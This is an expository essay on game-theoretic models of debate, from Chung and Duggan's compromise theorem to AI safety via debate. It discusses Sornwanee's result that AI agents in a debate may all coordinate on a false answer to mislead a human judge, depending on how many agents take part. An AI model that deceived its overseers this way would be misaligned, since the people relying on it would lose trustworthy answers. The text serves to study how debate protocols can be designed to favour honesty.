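# Does a debate between self-interested players reach the truth?

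## Players, positions and equilibrium in a debate

A debate is an exchange of arguments between parties who support different answers to a question. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats this exchange as a game. The debaters are the players, their possible statements are the moves, and each player wants a particular outcome. Political theorists use such models to study public deliberation, and computer scientists use them to study argument between software agents. The idea also has supporters in AI safety research, where *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge who knows less than either. All these fields face the problem that a player who wants to win gains nothing from the truth as such, so it is not obvious why the winning position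 should be the true one.

### The parts of a debate game

A model of a debate has to specify who the players are, which positions they can argue for, what arguments they have, who moves when, how the outcome is decided, and what each player gets from it. These choices vary widely between models.

Chung and Duggan (2020), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, model debate without a judge. In their running example, a wife and husband are choosing between a minivan, a luxury sedan and a sports car as the family car. An argument is a criterion that ranks these positions. The minivan ranks first on cost, the sports car on performance and the sedan on fuel economy. One car starts as the status quo. At each turn a player proposes a car and backs it with an argument, and if the car beats the status quo by that argument, it becomes the new status quo. The players can reuse an argument only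 for a car that ranks higher on it than every car it has already made the status quo, which stops the debate from going round in circles. Eventually the status quo stops changing, and each spouse's payoff depends only on the car that remains.

Models of AI debate have a judge. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), both debaters know the true state of the world and the judge does not. Each debater picks an answer, the two take turns arguing, and the judge checks one fact. The judge then rewards one debater at the other's expense, and that debater's answer becomes the outcome. Kovařík and Carey do not count the judge as a player. The judge has no payoff and follows a fixed rule, so replacing a good judge with a poor one changes the rules of the game.

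The judge can also choose those rules. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who consults two economists, one in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against, and asks each for four historical examples. The politician announces in advance how the decision will depend on the examples, and the economists submit them at the same time. Neither can invent an example, because the politician checks all eight. Evidence that a player can withhold but cannot fake is called verifiable evidence.

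The players in these models are self-interested in the sense that their payoffs depend on which position is adopted in the debate, whether or not it is true. *Argumentation and Game Theory* (Rahwan and Larson, 2009), a survey chapter for computer scientists, describes self-interested agents as interested only in furthering their own goals, which may or may not coincide with other agents' goals. Such players need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Chung and Duggan, for example, allow that each side may sincerely believe its favourite policy is best for society.

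Honesty, by contrast, is a matter of conduct. A player who follows an honest strategy asserts only what it believes to be true, and a self-interested player will do this whenever that serves its interests. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a survey of alignment schemes, concludes that an AI debater who is free to choose a position will defend the one most likely to win. It leaves open whether that position is the honest one.

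### A debate of two moves

Suppose two experts argue before an auction house about who painted a picture. The first speaker argues that a famous master did, and the second that one of the master's pupils did. The first speaker has two arguments but time for only one. Argument *a* is that the brushwork resembles the master's. The second speaker can rebut it by showing that the pupils learned to copy the brushwork. Argument *b* is a genuine bill of sale from the right date that names the master, and the second speaker cannot rebut it. After the first speaker's move, the second speaker either replies or stays silent. The auction house attributes the picture to the master unless the second speaker rebuts the first speaker's argument. Each player gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

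| First speaker raises | Second speaker | Position adopted | Payoff to first speaker | Payoff to second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | replies | pupil | −1 | 1 |
| *a* | stays silent | master | 1 | −1 |
| *b* | replies | master | 1 | −1 |
| *b* | stays silent | master | 1 | −1 |

The payoffs in every row add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article by Turocy and von Stengel (2003), defines such a game as zero-sum. The game also has perfect information, since the players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

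Games of this kind can be solved by backward induction, which starts with the last move and works towards the first. If the first speaker has raised *a*, the second speaker gets 1 from replying and −1 from silence, and so replies. If the first speaker has raised *b*, the second speaker gets −1 whether or not they reply. The first speaker can therefore foresee getting −1 from raising *a* and 1 from raising *b*, and so raises *b*, and the auction house attributes the picture to the master.

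A strategy in game theory is a complete plan that covers even situations that never arise. The second speaker's plan therefore has to include a response to *a*, although the first speaker will not raise it. Two plans form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own plan while the other player's plan stays the same. "Raise *b*" and "reply to *a*" form a Nash equilibrium. "Raise *b*" and "stay silent after *a*" also form one, because silence would be a poor reply to *a* but *a* is never raised. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out this second pair, because it requires each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point of the game, including points that are never reached. Here both equilibria lead to the same attribution. As Kovařík and Carey note, a player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

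The entries in the table are the same whoever painted the picture. If the master did, the first speaker raises *b* and wins, and the outcome is true. Now suppose that a pupil painted it, the workshop sold it under the master's name, and the papers that would have shown this burned long ago. The bill of sale is still genuine and the second speaker still has no effective reply, so the first speaker again raises *b* and wins, but the outcome is false.

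The reasoning is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the truth. "Cannot be rebutted" means only that the other player has no move that defeats the argument within the rules and with the materials at hand. Both sound and misleading arguments may meet this condition. If speakers could find an argument that cannot be rebutted only when their position was true, the same self-interested reasoning would lead to the truth every time. Irving and colleagues base AI debate on roughly this kind of claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

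Their notation for a debate of two moves has the same structure as the auction-house example. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob answers with *y*, and the judge *H* returns 1 if convinced of Alice's side of the question *q*. Alice can win if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement *x* to which every possible answer *y* fails. The bill of sale is such an *x*. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every", and backward induction works through them in the same way from the end.

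### Turns, threats and stronger kinds of equilibrium

The order of moves matters more when the players have some interest in common. Rahwan and Larson give the example of a couple, Alice and Brian, planning a day out. Alice prefers the ballet and Brian a soccer match, but each would rather go to the other's choice than stay at home, so each gets a payoff of 2 for their own choice, 1 for the other's and 0 for staying at home. Each has an irrefutable objection to the other's choice. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, which rules out the soccer, and Brian can say that his ex-wife will be at the ballet, which rules out the ballet. If both raise their objections, they stay at home.

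When the two announce their arguments simultaneously, the game has four Nash equilibria in which neither randomises. Two end at the ballet and two at the soccer match, so Nash equilibrium does not predict where they will go. If they speak in turn and Alice begins, backward induction gives a single outcome. She opens by mentioning her illness. Brian could retaliate by mentioning his ex-wife, but he would then be at home with a payoff of 0 instead of at the ballet with a payoff of 1, so he doesn't, and they go to the ballet. If Brian begins, he opens by mentioning his ex-wife and they go to the soccer match.

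Brian might try to avoid this outcome by announcing beforehand that he will mention his ex-wife whatever Alice says. If Alice believed him, she would do best not to mention her illness and to settle for the soccer, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. But once she had mentioned it, carrying out the threat would hurt Brian too. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, and subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on one.

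Both kinds of equilibrium assume that players predict one another correctly. A dominant strategy does not need this assumption, since it is best whatever the other player does. In the dispute over the painting, "raise *b*" is weakly dominant because it always wins, whereas "raise *a*" wins only against a silent opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI debate protocol in which honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. It compares this protocol with an earlier one that relied on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Under the earlier protocol, every dishonest strategy had a winning reply, but the right reply could depend in complicated ways on which dishonest strategy was used. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when the winning strategy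 does not depend on the opponent's.

### Three meanings of unanimity

Writers on debate use "unanimous" to mean at least three different things, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

Chung and Duggan say that players reach unanimous agreement when they end on one position, where the status quo has stopped changing and neither player can dislodge it. The players still want opposite things, and neither has changed its mind about which car is best. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, uses "agreement" to mean that all the AI agents give the same answer, even though they may know it is false.

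People can also come to share a belief. In the jury model of *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), jurors on the losing side make their evidence public, and once all the jurors have absorbed all the evidence for the better alternative, they are convinced that it is better. Identical verdicts are weak evidence of such persuasion. In an experiment with AI judges, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that having the judges reconsider each case without seeing one another's verdicts raised the share of unanimous cases from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four-fifths of the rise that a full round of debate produced.

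Finally, a voting rule can require everyone's consent, as in many criminal juries. Such a rule is part of the game and can apply even while the voters disagree. Chung and Duggan's debate has no vote. They contrast it with work by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, in which people with private information talk before voting between two alternatives and the voting rule can affect the outcome.

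In what follows "unanimity" means that all players end on the same position, whatever they believe.

### What it means to track the truth

A debate can track the truth only if one of its positions is true. Chung and Duggan's model does not identify any position as true, and in a debate over which family car to choose, there may be no true position. Kovařík and Carey assume there is a true answer and measure how far each answer lies from it. The debate error is this distance for the answer the debate adopts. A debate is truth-promoting in the worst case, up to a tolerance ε, if the error is at most ε in every possible state of the world and every Nash equilibrium. It is truth-promoting in expectation if the average error over the possible states is at most ε in every equilibrium.

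The same debate can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose that among disputed pictures with a genuine bill of sale, the bill names the right painter nine times in ten. The auction house then reaches the truth in these disputes with probability 0.9, which may be good enough for many purposes. The procedure still fails the worst-case standard, because it gets the workshop picture wrong every time. That probability also holds only for this mix of pictures. If dealers learned to bring mainly workshop pieces with genuine bills of sale, it would fall even if the rules and the way people argue stayed the same.

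Heckett and Conitzer measure average error. When the judge must find out which side has the better case, the error is the probability that the wrong side wins. Li and colleagues aim at the worst case, and criticise the earlier protocol because its guarantee allowed the debaters to be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. Their own guarantee leaves a small probability that a false claim survives, but the bound applies to each question separately.

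Truth-tracking will mean here that the equilibrium outcome is the true position, either always or with a stated probability.

### Where the theories part

These models lead to four views of debate between self-interested players. Chung and Duggan argue that two players with opposite preferences settle on a single compromise position, wherever the debate starts. Sornwanee argues that agents who answer in turn all join the side they expect to win, which may be true or false depending on the number of agents. Heckett and Conitzer, like others, think that rivalry brings out the truth under well-chosen rules, because the side that is right usually has more evidence. Irving and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, want to design AI debates in which honesty is the winning strategy.

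These views differ on whether the arguments that win a debate point to the truth, and on whether agreement among the players is any sign that they have found it. The views also depend on whether people and AI models play as the theory says. The same doubt applies to the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which treats debate as a way of teaching a model, considers a human judge who sometimes decides a debate wrongly.

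## The case that opposed players settle on one compromise

Chung and Duggan's model of debate has no judge who might decide wrongly. The debate ends when the arguments run out, and the position then standing is the result. They built the model in response to the political scientist William Riker, who had called election results meaningless because different voting procedures can turn the same preferences into different winners. Many theorists of democracy hoped that reasoned public discussion would be less arbitrary. Chung and Duggan compare three forms of discussion and argue that a debate between opponents comes closest to meeting this hope.

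### Arguments as rankings

The model begins with a finite set *X* of positions and a finite set *A* of arguments. For any two positions *x* and *y*, *p*(*x*, *y*) stands for the set of arguments that support *x* over *y*. No argument can support *x* over *y* and also *y* over *x*, but it must support one of the two, so it is never neutral. If it supports *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it also supports *x* over *z*. Chung and Duggan prove that under these assumptions each argument amounts to a ranking of all the positions, without ties. For the couple choosing a car, the rankings are:

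| Rank | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | sedan | minivan | sports car |
| Second | minivan | sports car | sedan |
| Third | sports car | sedan | minivan |

The husband and wife both accept this table, including that the minivan is the cheapest, and disagree only about which car to buy. Real opponents often use the same consideration to argue for opposite conclusions, as when one person defends a tax cut and another a tax rise because each says it will help economic growth. Chung and Duggan would count two arguments here, one about incomes and profits and the other about environmental and social costs.

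### Discussion without strategy

In the first two forms of discussion, nobody is trying to win. A fixed schedule determines which position comes up next and with which argument, and every pairing of position and argument that could replace a status quo keeps coming up.

In a myopic discussion, a proposed position replaces the status quo whenever it ranks higher on the argument at hand, whatever happened earlier. Chung and Duggan give an example that starts with the sports car. The minivan replaces the sports car on fuel economy, and the sedan replaces the minivan on fuel economy. The sports car then replaces the sedan on cost, and the minivan replaces the sports car on cost. Finally, the sedan replaces the minivan on performance, and the sports car replaces the sedan on performance. After these six steps the couple are back at the sports car, and the cycle can repeat forever. A myopic discussion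 can end only on a position that ranks first on every argument, and here no car does. It can even keep returning to a position that is worse than some other position on every argument.

Constructive discussion adds the car debate's rule that an argument can be reused only for a position that ranks higher on it than the last position it supported. Because the rankings are finite, the changes have to stop. Chung and Duggan's Theorem 3 adds that the final position ranks first on at least one argument, which is the one behind the final change. If another position ranked higher on that argument, that position would eventually come up in the schedule and there would be another change.

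Theorem 4 shows that any position that ranks first on some argument can be the final one if the schedule leaves that argument until the end. Suppose the couple start with the sedan, replace it with the minivan on cost, replace that with the sports car on performance, and return to the sedan on fuel economy. Each argument has now led to its top-ranked car, so the couple buy the sedan. If they instead go from the minivan back to the sedan on fuel economy and only then raise performance, they buy the sports car. The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson suspected in 1997 that the result of a political debate depends on the order in which people speak. In constructive discussion it does, and whoever sets the schedule can choose the winner from among the top-ranked positions, so Riker's complaint about voting applies to discussion as well.

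### The debate game and the compromise position

The third form, debate, keeps the rule on reusing arguments but lets two players make the schedule as they go. Player 1 speaks on odd turns and player 2 on even ones. On each turn, the speaker proposes any position with any argument, or defends the status quo, which leaves it in place. The game has perfect information, and as before, only the final position matters to the players. Their preferences are exactly opposed, meaning that whenever player 1 prefers *x* to *y*, player 2 prefers *y* to *x*, and neither is ever indifferent. Chung and Duggan can therefore treat the game as zero-sum.

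Let *x*ₐ be the position that ranks first on argument *a*, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two players' payoffs. The compromise position *m* ranks first on at least one argument and satisfies two inequalities:

#{*a* ∈ *A* : *u*₁(*x*ₐ) > *u*₁(*m*)} ≤ |*A*|/2

#{*a* ∈ *A* : *u*₂(*x*ₐ) > *u*₂(*m*)} ≤ |*A*|/2

The left-hand side of the first line counts the arguments whose top position player 1 prefers to *m*, and the second line does the same for player 2. Neither count may exceed half the number of arguments. *m* is therefore a median, the middle position when the top positions, one for each argument, are ordered from player 1's least favourite to player 1's favourite. When the number of arguments is even, there are two middle places, which may hold different positions. Both positions then satisfy the inequalities, and the compromise is the one that player 1, who speaks first, prefers.

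Theorem 5 states that the debate game has at least one Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium ends on the compromise position, whatever the initial status quo.

In the car example, the wife is player 1. She likes the sports car best, then the sedan, then the minivan, and her husband's order is the reverse. Of the three arguments, only performance puts the sports car first, and only cost puts the minivan first. So one argument puts first a car she prefers to the sedan, and one puts first a car he prefers to it. Both counts are below one and a half, so the sedan is the compromise position. The sports car fails the second inequality because two arguments put first a car the husband prefers to it. The minivan fails the first inequality in the same way.

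### The car debate, move by move

Chung and Duggan describe one equilibrium path that leads to the sedan from any starting point.

| Turn | Speaker | Proposes | Argument | Arguments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wife | minivan | cost | performance, fuel economy |
| 2 | husband | sports car | performance | fuel economy |
| 3 | wife | sedan | fuel economy | none |

Oddly, each spouse begins this debate by recommending the car they like least. The wife would prefer to propose the sports car at once, but performance is the only argument that ranks it first, and she could use that argument only once. If she did, her husband would reply by proposing the sedan on fuel economy. Only cost would then remain, and it would lead them to the minivan, her worst outcome. She therefore proposes the minivan herself, using up the cost argument. The minivan becomes the status quo, but neither of the remaining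 arguments ranks it first.

The husband's favourite car, the minivan, is now the status quo. If he agreed that the price is very good and left it there, his wife would replace the minivan with the sedan on fuel economy. Only performance would then be left, and she would end up with the sports car. To prevent this, he proposes the sports car himself, which uses up the performance argument. His wife's favourite is now the status quo, but she cannot keep it, because fuel economy is the one argument left and her husband will propose the sedan if she does not.

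So each player uses up the argument that most favours the other while there is still time to undo the result. The wife could also have supported the status quo on her first turn. Her husband would then have used up performance, she would have used up cost, and fuel economy would again have come last. The theorem guarantees a single conclusion, but several sequences of moves may lead to it.

### Why the theorem holds

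Chung and Duggan's proof is an induction on the number of active arguments, meaning those that can still change the status quo. When only one is left, the debate ends on that argument's top position. If the debate were going to end anywhere else, one of the players would prefer the top position, because their preferences are opposed. That player could propose it, and nothing could replace it afterwards.

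Now suppose that five arguments are active, that player 1 is about to speak, and that the theorem holds for any smaller number of arguments. Number the arguments' top positions from 1 to 5 so that player 1 likes 5 best and player 2 likes 1 best. The compromise is position 3. Player 1 can secure it by proposing position 1 with the argument that puts it first, which uses up that argument. Positions 2, 3, 4 and 5 remain, and player 2 is about to speak. With an even number of positions, the player about to speak gets whichever of the middle two they prefer. Player 2 prefers 3 to 4, so the players settle on 3.

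Player 1 has no better move. Using up the argument for position 2 also leads to 3, but using up the argument for 3, 4 or 5 leads to 2. If player 1 leaves everything as it is, player 2 can use up the argument for 5. That leaves positions 1 to 4, with player 1 speaking next, and the outcome is again 3.

The reasoning for an even number is similar, except that waiting can now lead to a worse result for the player who waits. With four active arguments and player 1 about to speak, the compromise position is 3. If player 1 uses up the argument for 1, then 2, 3 and 4 remain, and the middle is 3. If player 1 waits, player 2 uses up the argument for 4, and the middle of the remaining three is 2. The husband faced this situation on the second turn of the car debate. The proof's other two cases, in which player 2 is about to speak, mirror these.

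An argument stays active when a player uses it for a position in the middle of its ranking. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that using an argument for a new position always removes that argument from the active list. This gap is easy to fill. The opponent can answer such a move as they would answer waiting, by using up the argument whose top position they like least, and the player who made the move gains nothing.

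The induction shows that every subgame perfect equilibrium ends on the compromise position. Every Nash equilibrium does too, because a given player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium of such a game. Neither player is indifferent between any two positions, so only the compromise position gives that payoff.

The debate amounts to the players taking turns to strike arguments off a list, much as opposed parties do in other settings. In *Adversarial Selection*, Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026) study how two parties with opposite preferences can pick jurors or test cases. When they need one item from an odd number, one party shortlists just over half of them and the other picks from the shortlist. With five jurors, a party that favours high-ranked jurors will shortlist the top three, and its opponent will pick the lowest of these, the median of the five. The result is the same if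 they swap roles. Cohen and colleagues cite some evidence of this pull towards the middle in real courts. In a 2014 study, Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson found that prosecutors tend to strike younger jurors and defence lawyers older ones, so people at both ends of the age range are less likely to serve.

The median outcome therefore holds under some changes to the debate rules, but it depends on the kind of game. Chung and Duggan also sketch a variant in which both players choose a position simultaneously, and each cares only about how many more arguments favour their own choice than the other's. With the couple's three arguments, the sedan beats the minivan, the minivan beats the sports car, and the sports car beats the sedan, each by two arguments to one. As in rock, paper, scissors, each player in equilibrium picks one of the three at random with equal probability,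 so the sedan is no more likely to be chosen than the other cars.

### What opposed interests contribute

Chung and Duggan argue that opposition between the players makes the outcome of a debate predictable. This is their reply to an objection they expect from critics, that people with opposite preferences will end in conflict or polarisation instead of agreement. In constructive discussion, the outcome depends on the order of proposals, which is set from outside. In debate, each player would like to exploit the order, but the opponent can foresee the attempt and block it, so they settle on an outcome that neither can improve on. Chung and Duggan also think opposition is realistic, since most theorists of deliberative democracy assume that citizens will go on disagreeing about moral and political questions however reasonable they are.

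They argue that the result does not depend on the starting point, is the best position by at least one argument that both players accept, and requires both players to make concessions. For these reasons, they think debate gives a decision more democratic legitimacy than either form of discussion does. This claim is about legitimacy and leaves open whether the compromise is true.

The first merit follows from Theorem 5. The other two are weaker than they sound. An option can be best by one argument and do badly on all the others, because only first places count towards the median. In the couple's rankings, the sports car beats the sedan on both cost and performance. The debate would still end with the sedan even if the sedan came last on performance as well as cost.

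The concessions also don't have to be equal. If two of the three arguments put the minivan first, the minivan is the compromise position, and the husband gets his favourite car. Chung and Duggan describe the first speaker's advantage as slight when the number of arguments is even, but it is slight only if the two middle positions are close together. If the couple consider only cost and performance, whoever speaks first wins outright. The wife would use up the cost argument and get the sports car, while the husband would use up the performance argument and get the minivan.

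The outcome also depends on how one counts arguments. Suppose the wife persuades her husband that performance is two considerations, acceleration and handling, and that the sports car ranks first on both. There are now four arguments. The middle positions are the sedan and the sports car, and the wife gets the sports car if she speaks first. If she can divide performance into three, she gets it whoever speaks first. The model takes the set of arguments as given, so it has no rule against this, and Chung and Duggan themselves divide economic growth into two arguments when it suits the case. Even if the starting point doesn't affect a debate's outcome, whoever draws up the list of arguments can still manipulate it. This seems a more serious weakness than the ones critics of game theory usually raise, because it remains even if both players are perfectly rational and exactly opposed.

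### When interests overlap

Few people who have to decide something together want exactly opposite things, as the zero-sum assumption requires. The couple may disagree about sports cars and still both dislike pickup trucks. Chung and Duggan answer this objection in a footnote. A position is Pareto efficient if no other position would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Between any two efficient positions, the players must disagree about which is better. One can therefore read the assumption to mean that the players have already set aside the options that both consider worse than some alternative and are debating the rest.

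The theorem holds only if they set those options aside. Suppose towing capacity is the only argument, it ranks the pickup first, and both spouses like the pickup least. If the debate starts with the sedan, neither will propose the pickup, and they will buy the sedan. If it starts with the pickup, no argument can replace it, and they will buy a car that neither wants. The outcome then depends on the starting point, which Theorem 5 was supposed to rule out. Here the proof fails at its first step, which requires one of the players to want what the last argument offers.

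A couple can probably agree to rule out the pickup. A parliament would find this harder, because members may not know each other's preferences or may hide them to bargain. The assumption fits best where the parties are adversaries. Cohen and colleagues defend it for litigation, arguing that there are only two sides, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that both have the same information about the available jurors or cases.

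When the players' interests overlap, the median may not be a good target. Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight studied how two parties should choose an arbitrator, without assuming that their preferences are opposed. Cohen and colleagues report that when one party draws up a shortlist and the other picks from it, the outcome is efficient and better for both than the median. No such improvement is possible when preferences are exactly opposed, as they are for Chung and Duggan's players, because any outcome that one party prefers to the median is worse for the other.

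### More than two players

Public debates usually have more than two participants, and the proof of Theorem 5 does not extend to them in any obvious way. With two opposed players, if using up an argument hurts one, it helps the other. With three, the wife might use up an argument that favours her husband and end up helping their daughter. The last step of the proof also fails, because with three or more players different Nash equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, even if the payoffs always add up to zero. In Sornwanee's model, where any number of AI agents answer in turn, adding one agent can reverse the result.

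If the members of each side all want the same thing, each side can be treated as a single player. Political parties and legal teams sometimes come close to this. Otherwise the theory is incomplete, and the related theory of voting by veto has a similar gap. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that Nejat Anbarci worked out in 2006 how two voters behave in equilibrium when they take turns striking out options. The result matches that of a more general veto rule, under which any number of voters eliminate options. The paper left open whether some game would lead more than two self-interested voters to the corresponding outcome.

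Another approach is to hold many small debates. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017), two people drawn at random from a large group bargain over a decision, and their result becomes the fallback for the next random pair. Each person reports an ideal position, and the result is the median of the two reports and the fallback. If the positions lie on a line and the two ideals are 2 and 8, a fallback of 5 gives a result of 5, and a fallback of 1 gives a result of 2. This game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which everyone reports their true ideal. Here too opposed players end on a median, and the procedure can be used for a whole population. But the fallback affects the result of each round, whereas the initial status quo has no effect in Chung and Duggan's debate.

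Large groups also tend to vote after talking, and Chung has since studied this combination with Tsuyoshi Adachi and Takashi Kurihara. Their main result is that no voting rule can satisfy unanimity and equality and also guarantee that people never lose by persuading others (summarised in Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between “Deliberation” and “Voting”*, 2023).

### Arguments that do not rank everything

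Theorem 5 also requires every argument to rank every pair of positions, and many ordinary arguments do not. Chung and Duggan discuss a buyer choosing between a suburban house and two downtown apartments, B and C. An argument based on floor area ranks the house first, then B, then C. An argument based on elevator speed ranks C above B, but it does not rank the house against either apartment because the house has no elevator.

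They solve this by refining the argument. They replace "has a faster elevator" with "has a faster elevator or, if that does not apply, has more floor area". The refined argument ranks the house first, then C, then B. They call the change harmless because the house is the only undominated position both before and after it. Position X dominates position Y if some argument favours X over Y and every argument that could displace X would also displace Y.

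In a debate the change may not be harmless, because the result depends on which position ranks first on each argument. Suppose two buyers with opposite preferences also consider distance from the city centre, on which C comes first, then B, then the house. They now have three arguments and must decide how the elevator argument should rank the house. If they fall back on floor area, the house ranks first on two arguments out of three, and the debate ends with the house. If they fall back on distance, C ranks first on two out of three, and the debate ends with C. Both refinements are consistent with the original elevator argument.

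The buyers could instead leave the elevator argument as it is. Constructive discussion would still end, since that part of Theorem 3 holds without complete rankings. But on elevators, nothing beats either C or the house, so that argument has no single top position. The compromise position is undefined unless every argument has one.

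## The case that players join the expected winner, right or wrong

Chung and Duggan's players want opposite things and argue until the arguments run out. Sornwanee studies AI agents that all want to end up backing the winning answer. These agents know the truth, and they predict one another so well that they agree before any argument begins. Whether the answer they agree on is true depends partly on how many agents there are.

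### How the agents are paid

A human wants the right answer to a question but does not know it, while each of *n* AI agents does. The agents answer one at a time, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all give the same answer, the human must accept it. Otherwise, they debate for *T* rounds, and in each round every agent presents one piece of evidence for the answer it gave. The human then picks whichever of the agents' answers seems most likely.

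The human in this model takes each piece of evidence at face value and forgets that an agent would have found something to support its answer in any case. Sornwanee calls this selection neglect. Each answer has a score *s*, and the human gives it a probability proportional to e^*s*. Each piece of evidence for an answer raises its score by 1 if the answer is false and by 1 + λ if it is true. λ (lambda) measures how much easier it is to argue for the truth, and is negative if the truth is harder to argue for.

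Suppose there are two possible answers, the human at first gives the true one a 10% chance, and λ is 0.1. The log-odds of the true answer start ln 9, or about 2.2, below even. If one agent argues for each answer, the log-odds rise by 0.1 per round, and the human comes to think the true answer more likely in round 22.

After choosing an answer, the human randomly picks one of the agents that gave it, and that agent receives a payoff of 1. If *k* agents gave the chosen answer, each has an expected payoff of 1/*k* from this pick. Every agent also receives ε (epsilon) if the human chooses the true answer, whichever answer the agent gave. Agents prefer the human to be right if ε is positive and wrong if it is negative.

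### Two theorems about even and odd numbers

Sornwanee's first theorem covers agents that would like the human to be wrong, on questions where the truth is easier to argue for (λ > 0 and ε < 0). Every agent gives the true answer if the number of agents is even and the false answer if it is odd. The second theorem covers the opposite case (λ < 0 and ε > 0), where every agent gives the true answer if the number of agents is odd and the false answer if it is even.

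Both theorems assume that the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium and that the question has exactly two possible answers. They also need three conditions on size:

|λ| < 1/*n*

|ε| < 1/*n*²

*T* > (ln π_max − ln π_min) / |λ|

Here π_max and π_min are the probabilities that the human initially gives to the likelier and the less likely answer. The bound on λ makes the number of agents behind an answer matter more than quality, so the answer with more agents always wins the debate. The bound on *T* makes the debate long enough to overcome the human's initial opinion, so if the agents split evenly, the answer that is easier to argue for wins. The bound on ε makes an agent care more about its share of the reward than about whether the human is right.

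### Two agents tell the truth

With two agents, λ > 0 and ε < 0, the payoffs are:

| First agent | Second agent | Human adopts | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + ε |
| true | false | true | 1 + ε | ε |
| false | true | true | ε | 1 + ε |
| false | false | false | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the first agent has told the truth, the second agrees, because it would share the reward by agreeing and lose the debate by disagreeing. If the first agent has given the false answer, the second would get 1/2 by agreeing. By telling the truth it wins the debate alone and gets 1 + ε, which is more than 1/2 because ε is above −1/4. So the second agent tells the truth in either case. The first agent foresees that it would lose if it lied, so it tells the truth too, although both agents would rather the human were wrong.

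### Three agents lie

A third agent makes ties impossible, and any two agents can now outvote the other one.

| First | Second | Third | Human adopts | First's payoff | Second's payoff | Third's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 1/3 + ε | 1/3 + ε | 1/3 + ε |
| true | true | false | true | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + ε | ε |
| true | false | true | true | 1/2 + ε | ε | 1/2 + ε |
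| true | false | false | false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| false | true | true | true | ε | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + ε |
| false | true | false | false | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| false | false | true | false | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| false | false | false | false | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the first two agents agree, the third joins them, since it would otherwise lose. If they disagree, the third decides the result and shares the reward with one other agent whichever side it takes. Its reward is 1/2 + ε for the true answer and 1/2 for the false one. Since ε is negative, it picks the false answer.

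If the first agent has told the truth, the second gets 1/3 + ε by agreeing, because all three then answer truthfully. It gets 1/2 by lying, because the third agent then joins it, so it lies. If the first agent has lied, the second would be alone if it told the truth, so it lies in this case too. The first agent therefore loses if it tells the truth and gets 1/3 if it lies, so all three give the false answer.

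### Which answer needs fewer backers

Sornwanee states results only for cases where λ and ε have opposite signs, but the proofs imply a general rule. An agent whose choice can still decide the debate prefers the answer that can win with fewer backers, because fewer agents will then share the reward. Earlier agents foresee this and join the same side.

When *n* is even and λ is positive, the true answer wins with *n*/2 backers, while the false one needs one more. The truth is then the better-paid side, and if λ is negative the falsehood is. When *n* is odd, both answers need (*n* + 1)/2 backers. If the last agent faces an even split, its share is the same either way, and only ε is left to decide. So the sign of λ settles the outcome for even numbers and the sign of ε settles it for odd ones:

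| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| λ > 0, ε > 0 | all true | all true |
| λ > 0, ε < 0 | all true | all false |
| λ < 0, ε > 0 | all false | all true |
| λ < 0, ε < 0 | all false | all false |

The two middle rows are Sornwanee's theorems, and the other two follow from the same backward induction. A single agent whose answer the human must accept also fits the pattern for odd numbers. Sornwanee notes that such an agent always answers falsely if ε is negative.

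Someone setting up such a debate could use an even number of agents if the truth is usually easier to argue for, and an odd number if the agents are well-disposed. Sornwanee similarly concludes that the right number depends on the agents and the problem. This advice is hard to apply because λ may vary between questions. Sornwanee allows for this, since some true answers have little evidence behind them. A debate with an even number of agents would then reach the right answer on exactly those questions where the truth is easier to argue for. Its average error could be low, but it would fail Kovařík and Carey's worst-case standard.

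The table's results are more robust for an even number of agents than for an odd number. With an even number and λ > 0, agents still tell the truth when ε is moderately negative. Two agents do so until ε falls below −1/2, and four until it falls below −1/6. With an odd number, an ε of minus one in a billion makes every agent lie. If ε is exactly zero, the last agent is indifferent when the earlier agents split evenly, and equilibria exist for both answers.

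This makes the result for odd numbers look alarming, but it also makes the result easy to reverse. If the agents differ in ε, only the sign of the last agent's ε matters, so one well-disposed agent in last place makes all three tell the truth. A small expected penalty for lying would also make them tell the truth, as long as it is larger than the size of ε. The human could create such a penalty by occasionally checking an answer after the fact. If the evidence for the truth is much stronger (λ above 1), one agent arguing for the truth outweighs two arguing against it, and all three tell the truth even if ε is slightly negative.

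### A debate in which nobody argues

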